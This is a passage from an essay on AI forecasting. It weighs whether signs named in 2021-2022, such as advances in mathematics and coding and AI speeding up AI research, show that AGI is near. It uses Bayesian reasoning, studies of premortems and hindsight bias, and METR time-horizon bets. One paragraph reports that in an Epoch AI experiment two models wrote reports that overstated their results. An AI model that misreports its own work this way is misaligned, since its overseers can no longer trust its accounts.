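OpenAI also released an AI solution to a problem in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts describes an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Researchers had looked for one for decades. In both cases the models worked on the problem itself, as a human mathematician would, and nobody translated a network's weights.

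The chess answer's narrator saw no obstacle to further improvement and was right about the overall trend, but progress was harder than the story suggests. Mowshowitz points out that, on OpenAI's measure, pretraining barely advanced between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models kept getting better because OpenAI improved the training that comes after pretraining.

### The "precipice of a criticality threshold"

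Tomás B. gave his own list on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in a comment posted as Bjartur Tómas on *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (mariushobbhahn, 2022). *Disagreement with bio anchors* criticised an influential forecast based on comparisons with the brain, partly for leaving out the help that AI could give to AI research. Tomás B. thought people were too quick to dismiss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and asked what it would look like to stand on the "precipice of a criticality threshold". Criticality is a term from nuclear physics for the point at which there is enough material for a chain reaction to sustain itself.

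His answer was models making "large strides in coding and mathematics", developers feeding them all of human scientific output, and corporations putting hundreds of millions of dollars into coding models. He already saw some of this happening. He thought that to cross the threshold, a model would have to understand the code that produced it and have some scientific intuition and common sense. This no longer seemed very far away to him, though he added that he was "no ML expert".

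AI has clearly made large advances in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test, a set of exceptionally hard problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed two months later. Models also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, and a proof-checking program confirmed the disproof.

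Coding has also improved greatly, but has further to go. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, grades changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In Anthropic's comparison the next month, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), recent models make software developers materially faster, whereas models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down.

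The sign involving scientific literature has partly appeared, though this claim is harder to check. Meta released Galactica, a model trained on about 48 million scientific papers and other reference material, the day before Tomás B.'s comment. It withdrew the public demonstration within three days, after users showed that the model made up plausible falsehoods. Today's leading models have clearly absorbed a great deal of science, but their developers rarely publish the training data, and much of the scientific record, including most failed experiments, never reaches the internet.

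The sums involved are far larger than he described. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in a single round in November 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

One reply to Tomás B. added that models in 2022 could "babble" code that sometimes worked, but nobody was using reinforcement learning to train them to write working code. The writer concluded that models couldn't yet improve themselves through programming. Developers have since started training models this way.

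### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Tomás B.'s threshold has a counterpart in economic models of research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do the research themselves on a fixed supply of computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a standard equation for how fast A grows:

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much a larger research effort helps after accounting for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ equals β, efficiency grows exponentially. If λ is larger, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, so efficiency grows faster than exponentially. Epoch AI reports some estimates in which λ is larger than β and some in which it is smaller.

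Even above the line, training time and the need for more computers could slow growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises the time that one generation of AI takes to produce the next, since truly runaway growth requires that time to shrink towards zero. Training a leading model still takes months. If the biggest software improvements help only in larger training runs, as the Transformer did, improving software will also require more computers.

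The equation describes AI doing the research, but in practice people still do an important part of it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and greater investment in the organisation.

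*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by Epoch AI, also gives grounds for caution. In a direct test, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. The older pair could evidently work with training code but lacked something like the scientific intuition in Tomás B.'s condition.

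Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report. Perhaps things had changed since the company collected its data, or perhaps he was thinking of how often it releases models rather than how fast their abilities grow. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements, though they describe only one company.

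Some outside evidence favours Kavukcuoglu. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure, so tests may miss part of the effect.

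nostalgebraist gives a good reason not to count the recent jumps in overall progress as part of this evidence. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then. If Anthropic's similar acceleration a year later came from the same kind of training, agents aren't needed to explain it either. AI is saving researchers a lot of work, and probably some time, but there is no clear sign yet that each generation is making the next arrive sooner.

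| Predicted sign | Who predicted it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One new algorithm needs 100 to 1,000 times less compute | BetaStar answer | Not appeared, though accumulated savings are probably that large |
| Experts see how it generalises | BetaStar answer | Partly appeared, with reasoning models |
| "Manhattan Project" race to scale it up | BetaStar answer | Partly appeared, as a race to scale existing methods |
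| AI translates learned weights into exact algorithms | Chess answer | Partly appeared, for small pieces and mostly under human direction |
| Large strides in coding and mathematics | Tomás B. | Appeared |
| Models fed all of human scientific output | Tomás B. | Partly appeared |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars for coding models | Tomás B. | Appeared |
| A model understands its own code and has scientific intuition | Tomás B. | Partly appeared, with intuition the weaker half |

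## Do these signs show that AGI is near?

Most of the signs that the 2021 and 2022 writers named have appeared at least in part, but that alone is weak evidence that AGI is near. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the signs are if AGI is near than if it is decades away, and Tomás B. asked only what people would expect to see if it were near.

### What a sign is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives

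odds after the sign = odds before × (probability of the sign if AGI is near ÷ probability of the sign if it is not).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, someone gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. They then see a sign that had a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the estimate rises to about 27%. If they had instead seen a sign with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio would be 9, the odds would rise to 2.25, and the estimate would rise to about 69%. Someone writing a retrospective could describe both signs in the same way, because the exercise only requires the probability of the sign if AGI is near, which is 0.9 for both.

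This person would learn more from the absence of a sign with the weaker ratio than from its presence. The probability of not seeing it is 0.1 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it isn't, so its absence would cut the estimate from 20% to about 6%. Rising investment in AI is probably such a sign. A collapse in spending would be a good reason to doubt that AGI was close, but spending could rise for years just because chatbots and coding tools sell well.

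Nobody can look up these probabilities, because there is only one history to observe. Kokotajlo did at least ask the companion question of what the world would look like if AGI were far off. If he was right that both camps would predict much the same exciting decade, many of the signs have likelihood ratios close to 1, like the sunrise in the Wittgenstein story.

Combining several signs is also difficult because they can share causes. Three signs with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the estimate from 20% to about 46%, but only if they are independent of each other both when AGI is near and when it is not. Three of Tomás B.'s signs (strides in coding, strides in mathematics and large sums for coding models) come partly from the same investment and training methods. If one of them made the other two almost certain whether or not AGI was near, all three together should raise the estimate only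 to about 27%, the same as one sign alone.

People can also disagree about the ratio itself. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025), the AI theorist Cole Wyeth argued that interest rates would be very high if AGI were arriving in 2030. A commenter replied that the big investors weren't thinking about AGI at all, and would behave the same way whether it was five, ten or twenty years off. If the commenter was right, ordinary interest rates are no evidence about whether AGI is near. Wyeth agreed that interest rates weren't a reliable guide, and said he had meant them only as an example of a reasonable baseline.

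### Looking back from an imagined future

The exercise can still be useful to someone who gives AGI a low probability only because they have never pictured how it would arrive. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo what he learns from writing stories that he wouldn't learn from ordinary forecasts. He said that writing out every step can make a possibility seem more plausible if each step turns out to make sense, or less plausible if the plot has holes that the writer can't fix. It can also raise new questions. He only thought to ask what chatbots would learn to say about their feelings when he reached that point in a story.

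Some experimental evidence supports this. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. People gave longer explanations, with more concrete actions, when the outcome was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. So in Tomás B.'s prompt, the instruction to take AGI's arrival as given was probably more useful than the date of 2031.

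The psychologist Gary Klein turned the idea into the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and then explains why. He wrote in 2007 that imagining an outcome as certain makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. That overstates the 1989 result, because the experimenters counted and classified people's reasons but didn't test whether they were correct.

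Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a university's plan for a flu epidemic and asked different groups to review it using a premortem, a list of pros and cons, or another kind of criticism. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is helpful if planners are usually overconfident, but the result doesn't show that the premortem groups judged the plan more accurately.

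Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely for no good reason. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win, although neither had learned anything about the election. Someone who finds AGI more plausible after writing a retrospective can't easily tell whether they have corrected an oversight or whether AGI seems more likely just because they imagined it.

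Hindsight bias adds to the problem. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff described little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some readers how they had ended. Those readers gave the reported ending a higher probability than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The narrator of the scale answer has some of this bias by design. The prompt encourages it anyway, since respondents have to explain why AGI's approach was obvious.

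Detail also makes a story more persuasive, although each added event can only make the whole story less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this on professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though an invasion was only one of the events that could lead to a break. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has only a 35% chance of coming true.

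### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, argued in 2017 that these difficulties won't disappear as AGI gets closer, because no unmistakable sign will turn up. He began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. People look to others to see whether there is an emergency, while trying to look calm themselves.

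According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm works by solving this social problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected plenty of signs before AGI, but thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

Yudkowsky gave historical examples of how even leading experts can fail to foresee a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the predictions failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts miss an imminent breakthrough.

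Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was putting away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Programs passed 90% in 2019, a little after the deadline, so the prediction was only just correct. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's lack of concern about the next several decades.

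The scale answer's narrator calls "Reward is Enough" the closest thing humanity had to a fire alarm, meaning that the paper was strong evidence that AGI was near. It was not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because most people never heard of it and the experts who read it disagreed about it. Even a correct proof that AGI was two years away would not be an alarm in that sense if only a few specialists believed it.

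In 2021 Katja Grace, who helped organise the Vignettes Workshop, objected that people deal with many large risks without any alarm of this sort. That seems right, and it weakens the suggestion that nobody will act in time, but not Yudkowsky's claim that the signs will stay open to dispute. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people still disagree about whether AGI is near. They would probably disagree even if it were thirty years off, so the disagreement isn't evidence either way.

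Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a closely related argument in 2021, in comments on a report about AI risk. He wrote that the world looks much as it did then when a technology is close, and that it might also look much the same when the technology is "a little far". He argued that experts point to specific technical hurdles only when a technology is very far off, and he thought AI had left that stage a few years before. He wouldn't have been shocked to hear that some group was on the brink of AGI, but he thought it could also take 10 or 20 years.

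Soares's argument explains how the same signs can be strong evidence against AGI being a century away, yet almost useless for telling whether it is two years away or fifteen, which is the question that matters most to a planner.

### Predictions fixed in advance

One way to guard against hindsight is to write down the signs first and let someone else check them. Kokotajlo did this in August 2021, a few weeks after Tomás B.'s thread, in a story called "What 2026 Looks Like". He started from the present and wrote what he thought most plausible for 2022, then what would most plausibly follow in 2023, and so on. The people answering Tomás B. had to write stories that reached AGI, but Kokotajlo had no required ending.

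*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its year-by-year figures, 19 were entirely correct, 9 were partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 out of 9 entirely correct for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. One of the best predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations; Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10²⁵. The grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some predictions, such as "the hype is building", are too vague to score with much confidence.

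Kokotajlo went through the rest with Collier. He had predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, and that developers would get better answers by letting models write "notes to self", which is close to how reasoning models work. He also expected a great deal of AI propaganda and an internet split into hostile camps, and thinks he was basically wrong about both. He was too optimistic about new chip factories, and he thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. His record is much better than the scale answer's, and it is good evidence that he understood where the technology was heading. It is less helpful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because his story ends before that happens.

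His later scenario, *AI 2027*, written with several colleagues, does go that far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by his own organisation, the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's three years would take a little over four and a half. Other forecasters have underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher found that software forecasts made on 14 January looked much too conservative by the following month.

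Those forecasts and a bet between Kokotajlo and Wyeth used METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Wyeth bet that horizons would level off before reaching eight hours, and Kokotajlo bet that they wouldn't. Another user who favoured Kokotajlo's side gave 2027 as the date. Wyeth expected language models to fail at longer problems because solving each one requires building up a new understanding of it.

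Wyeth conceded the bet in early 2026, after METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated Claude's horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in its statistical model and lowered the estimate to about 12. Wyeth wrote that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not, though he still gave some weight to much later dates. He said this measurement wasn't the main reason he changed his mind. He planned to move to research that would be useful sooner. At Kokotajlo's request, the stake went to the charity GiveDirectly.

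The bet was a good test because the two men gave the same event very different probabilities. But the measurement was less precise than the bet's clear result suggests. METR's original estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours because its task set included too few long tasks. METR (2026) also notes that different conventions for timing people could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, and that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it timed. The METR researcher who had been too conservative doubts that the measure will still make sense for tasks lasting several weeks.

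One participant in the discussion of the bet could easily imagine models passing METR's eight-hour tests, but didn't expect them to do a real software engineer's day of work reliably. For that person, Kokotajlo's win was hardly evidence that AGI was near, because models were about as likely to pass the tests if AGI was still far away.

Anthropic has made a bolder public prediction, of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance of happening. The article gave Anthropic credit for making a prediction, but wished the company had also said what it expected to happen along the way. Without such intermediate predictions, outsiders have to wait until 2027 to judge the forecast.

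### What people expect now

Two founders of DeepMind expect AGI within a few years. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis expected it in two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer," according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and gave a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

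Legg and Hassabis define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few people could pass that test. Legg's forecast could therefore come true in 2027 without any system meeting Hassabis's standard. Both men know far more than outsiders about what DeepMind is building, so their forecasts deserve attention, but they have also spent their careers trying to build AGI, so they aren't disinterested.

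In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. The models' weak results when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method are consistent with this gap.

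Earlier sceptics' reasons have held up less well. A commenter on Wyeth's 2025 post asked him almost the same question that Tomás B. had asked, which was what the world would look like if AGI were coming before 2030. Wyeth replied that it would look much as it already did, with some differences. Language models would have produced a few novel insights. AI would have been getting steadily more useful to him, and it hadn't. Claude would be better at Pokémon, driverless cars might be more common, and hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, would be easier to get rid of. He also thought that METR's graph would look different, and said he would change his mind if its trend held up.

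Results in 2026 have clearly made his doubt about new insights out of date. In November, as Sophie Huiberts reported, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The disproof also contradicts the view of a sceptic in a later thread, who thought language models would remain "solvers of already solved problems". METR's trend held up, and METR now finds that AI makes programmers materially faster. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, though with software built to help it.

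Driverless cars are more common too. Waymo's cars give over half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), but the company paused freeway trips nationwide in November after California barred its cars from freeways. Of the items on the list, hallucination has held up best, as the overstated reports in Epoch AI's experiment suggest. Wyeth has added a note to the top of his post: "It looks like I was wrong!"

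How strongly the new mathematics suggests that AGI is near depends on how likely such results would be if AGI were far off. The commenter who questioned Wyeth's list thought AI wouldn't do novel research until AGI was extremely close. If so, the 2026 results are very strong evidence. But Yudkowsky wrote in his 2017 essay that when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, people learned something about AI and also learned that chess could be played well without general intelligence. The same may be true of mathematics, since computers can check proofs and developers can train models on millions of checked attempts.

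The comparison is limited because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems also write software and answer questions about law. Still, progress on open-ended work would now be a better sign that AGI is near than a proof of another famous theorem. If minimal AGI is going to arrive by the end of 2027, the gap that Kapoor and his colleagues describe should narrow soon, but they think it is growing.
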